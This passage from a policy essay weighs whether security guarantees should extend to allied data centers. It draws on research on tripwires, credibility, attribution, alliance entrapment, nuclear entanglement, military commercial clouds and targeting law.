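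Steven Ward and Paul Musgrave studied troops stationed abroad more directly, in work they described in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (2018). They showed each of 1,200 people recruited online five pairs of hypothetical invasions, varying 15 details at random to estimate the effect of each detail separately.

| Detail of the scenario | Change in support for intervening |
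|---|---|
| American troops stationed in the victim country, compared with none | About 3 points higher |
| Alliance treaty with the victim | About 5 points higher |
| Even odds of success, compared with near-certain success | About 6 points lower |
| Probable failure, compared with near-certain success | About 15 points lower |
| Several thousand American casualties, compared with several hundred | About 8 points lower |
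| More than 10,000 American casualties, compared with several hundred | About 17 points lower |

Deploying tens of thousands of troops made no more difference than deploying a few thousand. But nobody in these scenarios had attacked the troops, and a tripwire is supposed to work by making such an attack trigger a wider response. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) covers that case and finds that attacks on deployed troops raise support for escalation only modestly, more from a desire for revenge than from concern about reputation. Musgrave and Ward's later article, *The tripwire effect* (2023), calls the effect "at best, far weaker" than analysts and policymakers commonly assume.

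*Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that even a small force does tie the defender's hands, because nationalism makes its loss hard to accept. A survey also cannot reproduce the week after a real attack, when funerals are on television and the president may want war. Americans reading online about an imaginary country are probably calmer than they would be then.

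The evidence suggests that a data center would make a poor tripwire. If killing soldiers moves public opinion only modestly, destroying servers will presumably move it less. Much of the effect seems to come from a desire for revenge, and few people would want revenge for damaged equipment. In Ward and Musgrave's experiment, treaties raised public support slightly more than troops did, so a formal promise might raise it more than the presence of American property does. But the respondents cared most about whether the intervention would succeed and how many Americans would die.

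Reiter and Poast recommend either sending enough troops to change the local balance of power or reducing the commitment. They worry about a fait accompli, in which an attacker seizes territory so fast that the defender would have to sacrifice too much to drive it out. Destroying a data center is a fait accompli that takes minutes, and no relief force can undo it. Enough interceptors to defeat most attacks would help, but an infantry brigade stationed nearby would not help much.

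The location of the forces also seems to matter. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani 2017) used data since the Second World War and found that deterrence failed more often when a larger share of American military capabilities was near an ally's territory but not on it, while capabilities on the ally's own soil improved deterrence. The United States can withdraw ships offshore without explanation, so an adversary may see them as weaker evidence of commitment than an air-defense battery beside the data center.

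Hardware on its own may add little credibility, though. A 2014 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser, as summarized by PoliSciData, examined foreign nuclear deployments between 1950 and 2000. It found that a formal alliance with a nuclear power helped to deter attacks but that stationing nuclear weapons on the ally's territory added no credibility. Air defenses differ because a battery has to be close to what it protects, whereas a guarantor can use nuclear weapons just as well from home.

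### Whether a broken promise would be remembered

R, the cost of breaking a promise, depends largely on whether anyone draws conclusions from the breach. American officials often say that they must stand firm in one place or lose credibility everywhere. If they are right, even an unimportant server hall might be worth defending to preserve American credibility in Taiwan or Norway.

Daryl Press disagreed in his 2005 book *Calculating Credibility*. He studied how leaders judged their opponents' threats in the crises before the Second World War and over Berlin and Cuba. He concluded that they mostly considered whether the opponent had the power to act and enough interest in doing so, and paid little attention to whether it had backed down before. Khrushchev set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet Western leaders kept taking his threats seriously as Soviet power grew.

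Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo answered in 2015 with a statistical study of disputes. States that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. They argued that studies of crises miss much of the effect of reputation, since a state with a strong reputation gets into fewer crises. They also pointed out that people judge a state's interests partly by its past behavior, so explanations based on reputation and on interests do not really conflict.

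Both can be right about compute. An adversary thinking of attacking a Norwegian data center would surely begin with present facts, such as NATO's forces and the value of the site. But it has no long record of disputes over data centers to judge Washington's commitment by, so the first few cases could strongly influence its view. If the United States did not respond to several attacks on commercial sites, Russia or China could reasonably conclude that it does not consider servers worth a war, but they would have much less reason to conclude that it would give up Norwegian territory.

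If a guarantor does nothing after an ally's server hall is burned, and it had never declared that it would defend the site, others learn only that it did not value the site highly. After a declaration, they would also learn that the guarantor makes promises it does not keep, which could weaken other guarantees that had been believable. This is a serious argument against including sites the guarantor would not defend for their own sake.

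### Knowing who did it

A saboteur who expects to remain anonymous has little reason to fear a security guarantee. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, note that a nuclear attacker could not expect to escape identification, because satellites detect missile launches and laboratories can trace nuclear material. They worry that AI, by contrast, could help produce sophisticated cyberattacks that investigators cannot trace, or flood an investigation with disinformation about who was responsible.

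In the model, the attacker multiplies the chance that the guarantor will identify it by the chance that the guarantor will then respond. An attacker who fires a missile at the site in the table that runs the ally's air defenses faces a 25 percent chance of a response, assuming everyone sees where the missile came from. A hacker who expects only a 30 percent chance of being identified faces a 7.5 percent chance of a response, which is below the threshold. The threat therefore deters a missile strike but not a hack, even though both would disable the same software.

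Secrecy can protect an attacker for only so long. After hackers disrupted Albanian government services in July 2022, Albania and the United States publicly blamed Iran in September. Albania expelled Iran's diplomats, and the United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. That was fairly fast, and governments can take such steps without being absolutely certain who was responsible. Air strikes two months after a hack on a data center would be much harder to justify to the public, since the data center might be back online by then.

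Early judgments about who carried out an act of sabotage can be wrong. When explosions wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines under the Baltic Sea in September 2022, some Western politicians immediately suspected Russia. German prosecutors later sought the arrest of Ukrainians. A guarantor that had promised to answer sabotage of infrastructure with decisive force might have retaliated against the wrong country, or been obliged to punish a friendly one.

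A guarantor that identifies the culprit may also be unable to prove it publicly. An intelligence agency may know who hacked a training cluster because it has hacked the culprit, and it will not want to reveal that. The guarantor can still respond, but its allies then have to trust its claim without seeing the evidence, and some will welcome a reason to doubt it. AI will help investigators as well as attackers, so attribution will not necessarily get harder. For now, though, a guarantee against missiles is much easier to believe than one against sabotage.

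Better monitoring may therefore deter attacks more than a tougher threat would. In the hacking example, doubling the chance of identifying the attacker to 60 percent would raise the combined chance of a response to 15 percent, enough to deter the attack without a new promise from the guarantor. But the guarantor would need companies to share their logs quickly and report damage candidly, which they have commercial reasons to avoid.

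### Recent doubts about American promises

The credibility of a new promise also depends on how people see the old ones. In February 2024 Donald Trump, then a candidate, told a rally that he had once warned an ally he would encourage Russia to do whatever it wanted to NATO members that spent too little on defense. He has now been back in office for nearly two years, and that period has been particularly uncomfortable for Japan.

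In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told Japanese lawmakers that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which might draw Japan into the fighting. China punished Japan repeatedly over the next seven months, and around the end of June 2026 it added 20 more Japanese organizations to its export-control list. *China's pressure campaign tests Trump's commitment to Japan* (Magnier, 2026) reports that Japan had expected stronger American support and felt betrayed. Analysts in the article attributed Washington's restraint as much to Trump's personality and outlook as to strategy, at a time when the war in the Gulf was also distracting the US government.

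The episode is more relevant to pressure short of an armed attack, a category that would include most sabotage of data centers. It gives a Japanese official some reason to doubt that Washington would confront China over a hacked cluster. It is not evidence that the United States would not defend Japan. Export controls are not an armed attack, American officials had reaffirmed in November that the treaty covers the Senkakus, and nothing in the treaty obliged Washington to do more.

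The Gulf states had doubts before the 2026 war. In October 2025, the risk-analysis company RANE thought Trump's order on Qatar would very likely deter further open Israeli strikes in the short term but was unlikely to stop Iranian ones during a cycle of retaliation. Its prediction about Iran proved correct. RANE also expected Washington to offer the other Gulf states more air defenses rather than more promises, and expected those states to keep looking for additional protectors, as Saudi Arabia had just done by signing a defense agreement with Pakistan.

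Statements can still reassure an ally, even one that knows they are easy to make. *Reassuring Allies in Times of Crisis* (2025), a survey experiment with South Koreans, found that diplomatic statements of support had a significant effect, as did conventional and nuclear military signals. A compute declaration might therefore calm investors and ministers in an allied capital without changing many minds in Tehran or Beijing.

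Allies who lose faith in a guarantee may pull away in ways that weaken it further. Leppo also surveyed South Koreans and found that an unreliable partner reduced their trust in an alliance and made them want less military integration. An ally that reacted this way might move its military software off American-owned clouds. It would then depend less on the United States, which would have less of its own at stake if someone attacked the servers.

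## Whether a guarantee would draw the guarantor into war

A promise firm enough to convince an adversary may also convince the ally, which can then take advantage of it. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described this problem in 1984 as an alliance dilemma. A state that commits itself only loosely risks abandonment, because an ally that doubts the commitment may settle with the adversary or look for another protector. A firmer commitment reduces that risk but makes entrapment more likely, in which the alliance draws the state into a war it would otherwise have avoided.

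The weaker ally faces the same dilemma. In the early 1980s, many Western Europeans doubted the American guarantee. Many also feared that American missiles in Europe would draw them into a nuclear war that started elsewhere.

### What counts as entrapment

Since 1971, Iran has controlled three small islands in the Gulf that the United Arab Emirates claims. If the Emirates tried to retake them because it was counting on American help, that would be moral hazard, whether or not the help came. If the United States then fought Iran only because it had promised to, that would be entrapment. Joining in because it already wanted to weaken Iran would not be.

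Moral hazard does not necessarily lead to war. Benson and colleagues cite a 2009 model by Amy Yuen in which an ally that expects help bargains harder, with little or no effect on the chance of war. They also review explanations of why a guarantor might join a war it does not want rather than break its promise to an ally. The guarantor may value the alliance more than it fears the war, or worry that the ally will change sides.

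Tongfi Kim defined entrapment more narrowly in a 2011 article. According to *Article Review 52* (Lind 2016), Kim uses the word only when an ally's hawkish behavior drags a country into war, which he thinks seldom happens. A guarantor can also be drawn into an unwanted war because someone attacked an ally that did nothing reckless. A Russian missile strike on a Norwegian data center would be an example. Restraining Norway would not prevent such a strike, so the guarantor could limit the risk only by deterring Russia or promising less.

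It is often hard to tell whether a patron is fighting its ally's war or its own. A small ally can draw in its patron more easily when the patron already regards the opponent as an enemy, according to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The ally may also have sympathizers inside the patron's government. The article's example is Israel as the ally and Iran as the opponent.

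### How a vague promise drew Britain into the Crimean War

In 1853 Russia demanded the right to protect Orthodox Christians in the Ottoman Empire, who made up about a third of its population. When the Ottoman government refused, Russia occupied two Ottoman provinces in what is now Romania. Britain had said for years that it supported the empire's "integrity and independence". Britain mainly wanted to keep Russia away from the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean, and no treaty obliged it to fight for anything else.

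In 1853 the Ottoman foreign minister, Mustafa Reshid Pasha, expected his country to lose to Russia if it fought alone, and he wanted to lure the other great powers in. His government escalated in stages, trying to look reasonable at each one. It accepted a compromise that Britain supported, but asked for changes that Russia was bound to reject. It then declared war and later sent a weak flotilla into the Black Sea. That November, Russian warships destroyed all but one of the flotilla's ships in the harbor at Sinope and killed about 4,000 sailors. The British press was outraged, and in January 1854 the British navy entered the Black Sea. The war that followed killed about 750,000 people.

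Nobody has proved that the Ottomans meant to lose the flotilla, and Britain had its own rivalry with Russia in Asia. But the British prime minister, Lord Aberdeen, complained at the time that the Turks had drawn his country in step by step.

This history counts against an ambiguous guarantee. A treaty usually limits what the guarantor owes, but Britain's informal promise had no clear limit, and the public thought it committed Britain to more than ministers had intended. The American commitment to the Emirates is similarly undefined. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favors military restraint, warns that partners without a treaty may wrongly believe they have American protection, and may then neglect their own defenses or provoke their enemies.

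### American conflicts since 1948

*The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (Beckley, 2015) is the best-known attempt to measure the risk for the United States. It examines all 188 militarized disputes that involved the United States between 1948 and 2010. A militarized dispute is any episode in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, so the list includes minor incidents as well as wars.

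For each dispute, Beckley asked whether an alliance had led American leaders to depart from the national interest, and he concluded that in 170 it had not. The other 18 showed some sign of an alliance's influence and came from only five episodes: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in those episodes, he found that the United States had other motives, limited its support or let its allies restrain it.

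Beckley also found at least four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating. In a well-known example of such influence, Britain's refusal to take part helped persuade Eisenhower in 1954 not to send bombers to rescue French troops at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. In seven more cases, the United States broke a commitment or stopped an ally from attacking someone else. These counts are probably too low, because the data exclude wars the United States stayed out of altogether.

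Jennifer Lind's main objection to Beckley concerns Vietnam. American officials argued that they had to intervene, and later that they could not leave, because Japan and the NATO allies would otherwise lose faith in American promises. Beckley gave the case little weight because the NATO allies did not actually want the United States to fight in Vietnam. He called it self-entrapment, a term he took from Richard Betts. Lind replies that this is how alliances draw countries into wars. A government starts to treat its reputation for keeping promises as a vital interest, and a war to protect that reputation then looks like one fought for its own reasons.

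She also objects that Beckley looked closely only at the 18 suspicious disputes. Korea is among the other 170, though Dean Acheson thought backing away there would badly damage American power and prestige. He also called South Korea important to the security of occupied Japan. The other 170 also include the crises over Berlin and Cuba, though American leaders worried constantly about their credibility in both.

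The 18 disputes are about a tenth of the total, but they include the Vietnam War, which killed more than 58,000 Americans. If Lind is right about Korea, the list should also include the Korean War, which killed more than 36,000.

Beckley makes a good case that allies have rarely manipulated the United States into fighting. His study is less reassuring about the danger Lind describes, which matters more for compute. A coverage declaration would be another US promise, and a president could feel obliged to keep it even if the ally was urging restraint. Lind adds that the Cold War may be a poor guide because there are reasons to expect less entrapment when two superpowers dominate the world.

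### Where a promise would add to the danger

The invented numbers from the earlier credibility example can also illustrate when a promise causes entrapment. The attacker holds back once the guarantor's stake in the site plus the harm it would suffer from breaking its word reaches 30, and a public promise adds 20 to that total. Assume the attacker's estimates are correct.

| Site | Guarantor's stake | Without a promise | With a promise |
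|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data center, nobody killed | 5 | Attack, no chance of a response | Attack, 5% chance of a response |
| Data center running the ally's air defenses | 25 | Attack, 5% chance of a response | No attack |
| Data center where 30 American engineers would die | 40 | No attack | No attack |

The promise works well for the air-defense site, because it prevents an attack that might have led to war. It is unnecessary for the site with the engineers. It does only harm for the ordinary data center, because the attack still happens and the guarantor might now go to war over it. With these numbers, a promise is useful only if the guarantor's stake is at least 10 but less than 30.

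The guarantee could make an accidental war more likely even if it made a deliberate one less likely. If a stray missile hit the air-defense site and the guarantor mistook it for an attack, the chance of war would be 25 percent with the guarantee and 5 percent without it.

This is an argument for covering a short list of sites rather than every data center, but it holds only if an attacker would gain no more from attacking the air-defense site than an ordinary one. An attacker preparing an air raid would gain much more and might accept the risk.

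### Emboldened allies and restrained ones

Benson and colleagues also report that dissatisfied states, those that wanted to change the status quo, started disputes in 69 percent of observations if they had an unconditional promise and 49 percent if they did not. Each observation covers one state's conduct toward one other state in a single year.

These rates are suspiciously high, probably because many of the states recorded as wanting to change the status quo were already in a confrontation. States without such a recorded wish started disputes in only about 0.3 percent of observations.

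The article's coefficients imply that a promise to help only if someone else attacks first made satisfied states about a third less likely to start a dispute, while an unconditional promise had no clear effect on them. Norway and Japan mostly want to keep what they have, so a promise to defend their data centers would probably not make them more aggressive.

A guarantor can also use an alliance to restrain an ally. Fang, Johnson and Leeds (2014), in *To Concede or to Resist?*, model a crisis among a challenger, its target and the target's ally. If the target values the alliance highly, the ally can persuade it to concede instead of fighting. Their statistical analysis supports this, and they conclude that allies can both deter challengers and restrain their partners.

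The United States should be able to restrain its Gulf partners, because it supplies them with weapons and chips that they would struggle to replace. After an attack on a data center, Washington could advise the Emirates to accept the damage and negotiate. But an ally that expects such advice may doubt the value of the guarantee.

Firm guarantees may prevent some crises but make the remaining ones more dangerous. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* examines disputes that challengers started against members of defensive alliances, using recent shifts in military strength to estimate how reliable each alliance looked. Less reliable alliances deterred fewer disputes, but those disputes were less likely to escalate. One plausible explanation is that a country unsure of its ally has more reason to settle. If guarantees covering compute work the same way, a firm one would prevent some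 strikes on data centers, but any that still happened would be more likely to lead to a larger war.

### Disputed territory

An ally has the most reason to take risks where it has a claim to press, which is often where the guarantor least wants to fight. When Armenia and Azerbaijan fought over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, Russia stayed out, saying its defense treaty with Armenia covered only Armenia's own territory.

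Wright and Rider (2014), in *Disputed territory, defensive alliances and conflict initiation*, tested whether alliances still deter when land is in dispute, since territorial disputes are unusually likely to turn violent. Using several measures of territorial competition and several historical periods, they found that a state was less likely to start a dispute with an opponent whose defensive alliance named that state as a target, even when the two were competing over territory.

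The American treaties with Japan and the Philippines do not name China, but the statements about the Senkakus and the South China Sea are clearly aimed at it. The result therefore probably applies to these treaties, though less directly than to a treaty that named China. The result concerns the challenger's behavior, so it leaves open whether the protected state takes more risks.

**Japan and the Senkakus.** American declarations have not stopped Chinese pressure around the islands. *Simmering Storm in the East China Sea* (Mason and Park, 2024) describes an uneven but very steep rise in Chinese ships and aircraft entering the area, with record activity in 2023. Mason and Park think Washington and Tokyo have relied too much on their conventional military superiority while China changes the situation by other means. They also credit the alliance with an important role in preventing military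 clashes. China may have chosen coast guard patrols partly because the American guarantee made seizing the islands too dangerous, but it might have preferred patrols anyway.

There is little sign that the declarations made Japan reckless. China was especially angry when Japan arrested a fishing crew in 2010, after their boat had rammed a Japanese coast guard vessel, and when the Japanese government bought islands in 2012. Both actions came before Obama's public statement of 2014, although the American policy was already decades old. The government bought the islands to keep a more provocative buyer from getting them. Japan has since spent more on its armed forces and coast guard, which Mason and Park treat as a response to Chinese incursions.

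In 2019 the United States said that its defense treaty with the Philippines covered the South China Sea, but President Rodrigo Duterte still sought good relations with China. The Philippines became more assertive after Ferdinand Marcos Jr. took office in 2022. His government publicized clashes with Chinese ships and gave American forces access to more bases. The United States strengthened the wording of its commitment in 2023, which may have encouraged this policy, but the change of president explains the timing better.

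The Philippine government also passed up a chance to draw the United States into a war with China when it decided that the June 2024 clash at Second Thomas Shoal was not an armed attack.

China kept up its pressure there as well. In both disputes, the declarations may have discouraged the use of weapons, but they did not prevent ramming, boarding or patrols. Similarly, a guarantee against missile strikes on compute could lead an attacker to cut power lines instead.

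Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, list the South China Sea among the places where a smaller conflict could draw in great powers. They break the risk into how often small conflicts occur, how often great powers become involved, how often their involvement escalates, and how often someone defuses the situation. No Cold War proxy conflict became a direct war between the superpowers. The paper attributes this partly to direct communication and to crises that left hours for decisions. AI could shorten that time and make it harder for a patron to restrain its partner, though it could also help governments manage crises. Kempkey and colleagues judge the likely direction of these effects but not their size.

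Although this is conjecture, an ally could test a guarantor at less risk with machines than with soldiers. It might put an unattended AI-run radar on a disputed reef where it would not have risked a garrison, and then claim that the guarantee covered the radar. The guarantor could avoid much of the problem by saying beforehand that the guarantee excludes equipment placed on disputed land after a certain date.

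### What a host of data centers might do

A guarantee could lead the host to take more risks, but the evidence for this comes from alliances between states, not from guarantees over compute. The nearest case is Qatar, which did not become noticeably more aggressive after Trump's order guaranteeing its security. But Qatar soon had good reasons to doubt the promise, so its caution is weak evidence of how a host would act if it fully believed a guarantee.

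A host with a guarantee might more plausibly buy fewer interceptors or let a company build in an exposed place. Since the attacks, the Emirates has been doing roughly the reverse by planning to disperse and protect its sites. But it has no American guarantee, so nobody can tell whether one would have made it less careful.

The Gulf states' prewar bet on American technology investment is evidence that some governments court data centers to get a security guarantee, but there is no good evidence that any government has obtained one this way.

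If the guarantee applied to American companies wherever they operate, as Emily Harding proposes, Amazon could extend it to another country by opening a data center there. A company's board would then help decide where the United States might have to fight, probably based on electricity prices and customer demand. The US government could prevent this by requiring separate approval for each site before the guarantee covered it.

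A host with enough compute could also become harder to restrain. In the 1850s Britain could not easily abandon the Ottomans because they controlled the straits. The Gulf states do not yet have that kind of leverage over the United States, but Taiwan comes much closer because of its chip plants.

The evidence is strongest for the reverse risk, that the ally is drawn into a war because its guarantor makes it a target. The Gulf governments did not start the 2026 war, but they suffered heavy losses from it. According to CSIS, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Iraq and Kuwait lost an estimated 6.7 million barrels a day of oil export capacity when the Strait of Hormuz closed. Goldman Sachs projected that a prolonged conflict could shrink the economies of Kuwait and Qatar by as much as 14 percent each.

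The data centers' contribution is less certain, since the American bases alone would probably have drawn Iranian attacks. Joseph Farsakh writes in the CSIS article that the Amazon systems serving Gulf banks were also processing targeting data for American forces, and that Washington had not meaningfully consulted Gulf governments about this. He gives no source for the claim about targeting data.

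Smaller allies have long worried about being drawn into their guarantor's wars. Lind notes that Japan feared being pulled into American wars throughout the Cold War but stayed out of them. *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) examines how South Korea dealt with the risks of entrapment and abandonment during the nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea. In 1994, when American officials considered bombing a North Korean reactor, President Kim Young-sam objected because Seoul would have been an obvious target for retaliation.

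A guarantee over compute could make this worse for the host. American forces might feel freer to use a data center that their government had promised to defend, and an adversary would have one more reason to regard it as American. Both effects are conjecture, but a host could reasonably ask for something in return, such as a right to refuse military work on its territory. A refusal would protect the host only if the adversary believed it, and the adversary cannot see from outside what the servers are running.

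## What happens when civilian, military and nuclear systems share compute

Suppose a data center in Osaka handles card payments for a supermarket chain and also runs the software that tracks aircraft for Japan's air defenses. An attack that shuts down the data center will disable both systems, whichever one the attacker meant to hit. Even if the attacker only wanted to hurt Japan's economy, the Japanese government might reasonably think bombers were on their way.

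Strategists call this kind of sharing "entanglement." They developed the theory to study nuclear weapons, so most of their examples are satellites and radars rather than data centers.

### From Posen to Acton

The political scientist Barry Posen set out the basic worry in his 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation*. In a large conventional war between nuclear powers, one side's bombs and torpedoes might destroy some of the other side's nuclear forces. The side losing them might respond with nuclear weapons, from a single demonstration shot to a full attack on the enemy's arsenal. It might also put its remaining forces on alert or let lower-ranking commanders decide when to fire, which would make an accident more likely.

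John Steinbruner seems to have coined the term "entanglement" in 2000, according to *Why Is Nuclear Entanglement So Dangerous?* (Acton, 2019). He had in mind Russia's early-warning radars, which were so close to any likely fighting in Central Europe that even a minor conflict might damage them.

In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, James Acton (2018), who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy program, shifted attention from the weapons to the systems that warn of attacks and carry orders. He argued that conventional weapons could increasingly reach these systems, even in space or far from the battlefield. Many of the systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. The United States also has fewer spares because it cut costs after the Cold War, and American, Chinese and Russian war plans increasingly emphasize attacking the other side's command systems.

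An attacker might hit a shared system to win a conventional battle and damage the enemy's nuclear command as a side effect. Acton calls this an incidental attack.

### How an incidental attack could spread

Acton's main example is the American early-warning satellite.

1. Russia fires conventional missiles at targets in Europe.
2. American satellites detect the launches and alert missile defenses, which shoot many of the missiles down.
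3. Russia attacks the satellites so that more of its missiles will get through.
4. The same satellites watch for nuclear attacks on the United States, so American officials now have a poorer view of Russia's nuclear missiles in the middle of a war with Russia.

Officials in Washington might conclude that Russia had blinded them to prepare a nuclear strike. Acton calls this mistake misinterpreted warning.

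American leaders might also feel pressed to act even if they did not expect a nuclear strike soon. American nuclear strategy includes plans to limit the damage of a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons before launch and intercepting others in flight. Finding mobile missiles takes very good sensors. If Russia or China were steadily destroying those sensors, American leaders might fear losing this option before they needed it. Acton calls this the damage-limitation window.

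Some readers took him to mean that the United States could disarm Russia or China this way, so he later added a preface saying he expects such operations to fail. His argument requires only that leaders be reluctant to give up the option, perhaps because they don't realize how badly it would work.

China and Russia instead fear that the United States could destroy their nuclear forces in a first strike. Russia's early-warning radars also track objects in space, so the United States might bomb one to protect its own satellites. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) explain in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* that Moscow could mistake this for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. It might then disperse its mobile missiles or put bombers on alert, and Washington might mistake that for preparations to use them. This danger is called crisis instability. Hacking makes it worse because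 the victim may not be able to tell whether code was written to spy or to destroy.

At least one of these shared systems is on allied soil. Acton (2019) wrote in *For Better or for Worse* that the radar at Fylingdales, in northern England, was the only one of America's large ballistic missile warning radars likely to play a significant part in defending against conventional missiles. Russia would thus have an ordinary military reason to attack it. Such an attack would fall under NATO's Article 5 and weaken American nuclear warning. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States threatened to consider using nuclear weapons in response to conventional attacks on such systems, a threat Acton found disproportionate and easy to dismiss as bluster.

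### Whether governments would really react this way

Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, think the danger from these weapons is greatly exaggerated. They argue that a government that fears losing its nuclear weapons does not have to use them first. It can negotiate, retaliate with conventional weapons, send its submarines to sea or hide its mobile missiles. Firing a nuclear weapon at a country that can fire back is nearly always worse, because it invites the attack the government feared.

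Lack of time is also an obstacle. If radar picks up a bomber 100 kilometers away, flying at 1,000 kilometers an hour, the defenders have six minutes. They are unlikely to identify it, reach their leaders, get a decision and launch a nuclear strike in that time.

Kroenig and Massa also argue that mixing nuclear and conventional forces can make war less likely. China, for example, has many missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, and an enemy hoping to disarm it would have to find them all. Kroenig and Massa looked at the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan, and found no case where such systems led to nuclear escalation.

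Later events seem to support them. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two Russian early-warning radars at Armavir, and an attack on another at Orsk failed four days later, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Droning Russia's nuke radars is the dumbest thing Ukraine can do*. In June 2025 Ukraine sent 117 smuggled drones against five air bases housing Russian strategic bombers. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* reports that the defense publisher Jane's confirmed at least 22 aircraft destroyed or heavily damaged. Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response to either operation. On the first day of the 2026 war, Iran damaged an American-made early-warning radar in Qatar, according to The War Zone's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call*, and that did not start a nuclear crisis either.

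But neither Ukraine nor Iran has nuclear weapons, so Moscow and Washington had little reason to think that the attacker was preparing a nuclear strike. Acton's examples involve wars between nuclear powers, where the theory has had much less testing.

Acton had already conceded much of Kroenig and Massa's objection in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities* (2018), where he wrote that nuclear use was possible but that milder responses were more likely, such as nuclear threats or conventional strikes deep inside Russia or China. Several of the safer options that Kroenig and Massa list, including bomber alerts and veiled nuclear threats, are steps that Acton expects the other side to misread. Their six-minute argument applies to a bomber already on its way. Officials who have lost a satellite have more time, in which they could reach the wrong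 conclusion or correct it.

Acton doubts that governments will notice the danger in time to avoid it. In 2018 no senior Pentagon official was clearly responsible for it. In *Entanglement*, Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov describe a "deeply rooted belief" among politicians and military experts, including Russian ones, that any escalation would be deliberate. Acton and colleagues point out that this belief is itself dangerous, because leaders who hold it take fewer precautions in peacetime and are more inclined to assume the worst about an ambiguous event in a war.

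Kroenig and Massa are probably right that a deliberate nuclear strike would be an unlikely response. Acton makes a good case that a conventional war could grow much larger before anyone had to decide whether to launch one, and this is the more relevant danger for data centers.

### What armed forces run on commercial clouds

In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for its Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, DefenseScoop reported. The contract, which the Department of Defense (2024) released in part, covers commercial cloud services at every level of classification, "from the strategic level to the tactical edge". Program manager Alee Long told AFCEA, a military communications association, that most of the work involves the levels used for sensitive unclassified and secret information.

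A bank and an air force can buy computing from the same company, and even draw on the same power line, without sharing a server. Fortune's (2026) claim that the boundary between commercial cloud computing and military operations had largely vanished therefore goes too far, as does the nearly identical claim in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk*.

The Pentagon keeps some of its computing separate, including in allied countries. DISA, the agency that runs many of its networks, offers a private cloud called Stratus in Hawaii, Japan and Europe. It is also installing the Joint Operational Edge cloud, which puts computing hardware near the forces that use it so they can keep working if they lose contact with distant data centers. DefenseScoop reported that one was running in Hawaii, another was going into Japan and a third was being set up in Germany. A DISA briefing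 also lists Bahrain among the operational and planned locations and says Amazon won the order.

Amazon therefore had a public cloud in Bahrain and an order for military cloud equipment, which was either already there or on its way. An Iranian officer with a satellite photograph and a list of Pentagon contracts could easily have assumed that the public sites Iran hit were used for military work, though this evidence does not show that they were.

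The evidence is better for a data center in the Netherlands. Just Security cites reports that an Israeli intelligence unit used Microsoft's cloud there to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls and run an OpenAI language model, until Microsoft cut off the unit's access in autumn 2025. If Iran had bombed the building, NATO's guarantee would have applied, and the Dutch government might have learned only then what the data center held.

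No public evidence shows that nuclear warning or command systems run in commercial data centers on allied soil. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes American nuclear command as a collection of ground, space and airborne systems, perhaps 250 in all, many of which the Pentagon is replacing. Two companies have announced cloud projects related to nuclear forces. One is moving Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear command and control, to a partly commercial "hybrid cloud", GovConWire reports. BAE Systems' *Connecting data to decision, without disruption* (2026) describes secure cloud services for the Air Force's nuclear modernization program. Neither company says in its announcement that launch orders or missile warnings will pass through a commercial cloud, and the services could instead support work such as email, personnel files or missile design.

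Governments keep secret which computers their nuclear systems use, so the lack of public evidence that these systems share compute with others is only mildly reassuring. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a CSIS study, finds that convenience, flexibility and lower costs have led governments to use nuclear warning and communications systems for conventional operations too. Governments could gradually move nuclear work onto shared clouds for the same reasons.

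### When a data center becomes a lawful target

Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the Amazon sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy forces. Just Security points out that the law requires an attacker to identify that role before attacking.

A building may lawfully be attacked only if it is a military objective, which means that it contributes effectively to military action and that attacking it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. It can contribute through its nature, location, use or purpose, which means its intended future use. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the 1977 treaty that contains this definition, but the definition binds them as customary law. The table applies Just Security's analysis to some typical cases.

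| What the attacker knows about the data center | Is it a military objective? |
|---|---|
| It runs a targeting model for enemy forces | Yes |
| It stores enemy intelligence, with copies elsewhere | Usually, but destroying it brings less advantage |
| It trained a military model before the war and now has only civilian users | No |
| Its owner has a military contract, but no military work runs or will run there | No |
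| It might be doing military work | The attacker should presume that it is civilian |

The last row is open to argument because no attacker is completely certain. How much doubt the law allows depends partly on what the attacker stands to gain and how many civilians a mistake would harm.

Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must weigh damage to civilian servers inside a building that has become a target. The United States and Israel would not weigh damage to servers that an attacker could not avoid hitting. The International Committee of the Red Cross would weigh it, and would forbid an attack if the civilian harm was excessive compared with the military gain. On either view, the attacker must consider foreseeable deaths elsewhere, such as those of patients in a hospital that loses a critical system. Loss of access to bank accounts would not count unless it led to physical harm such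 as hunger.

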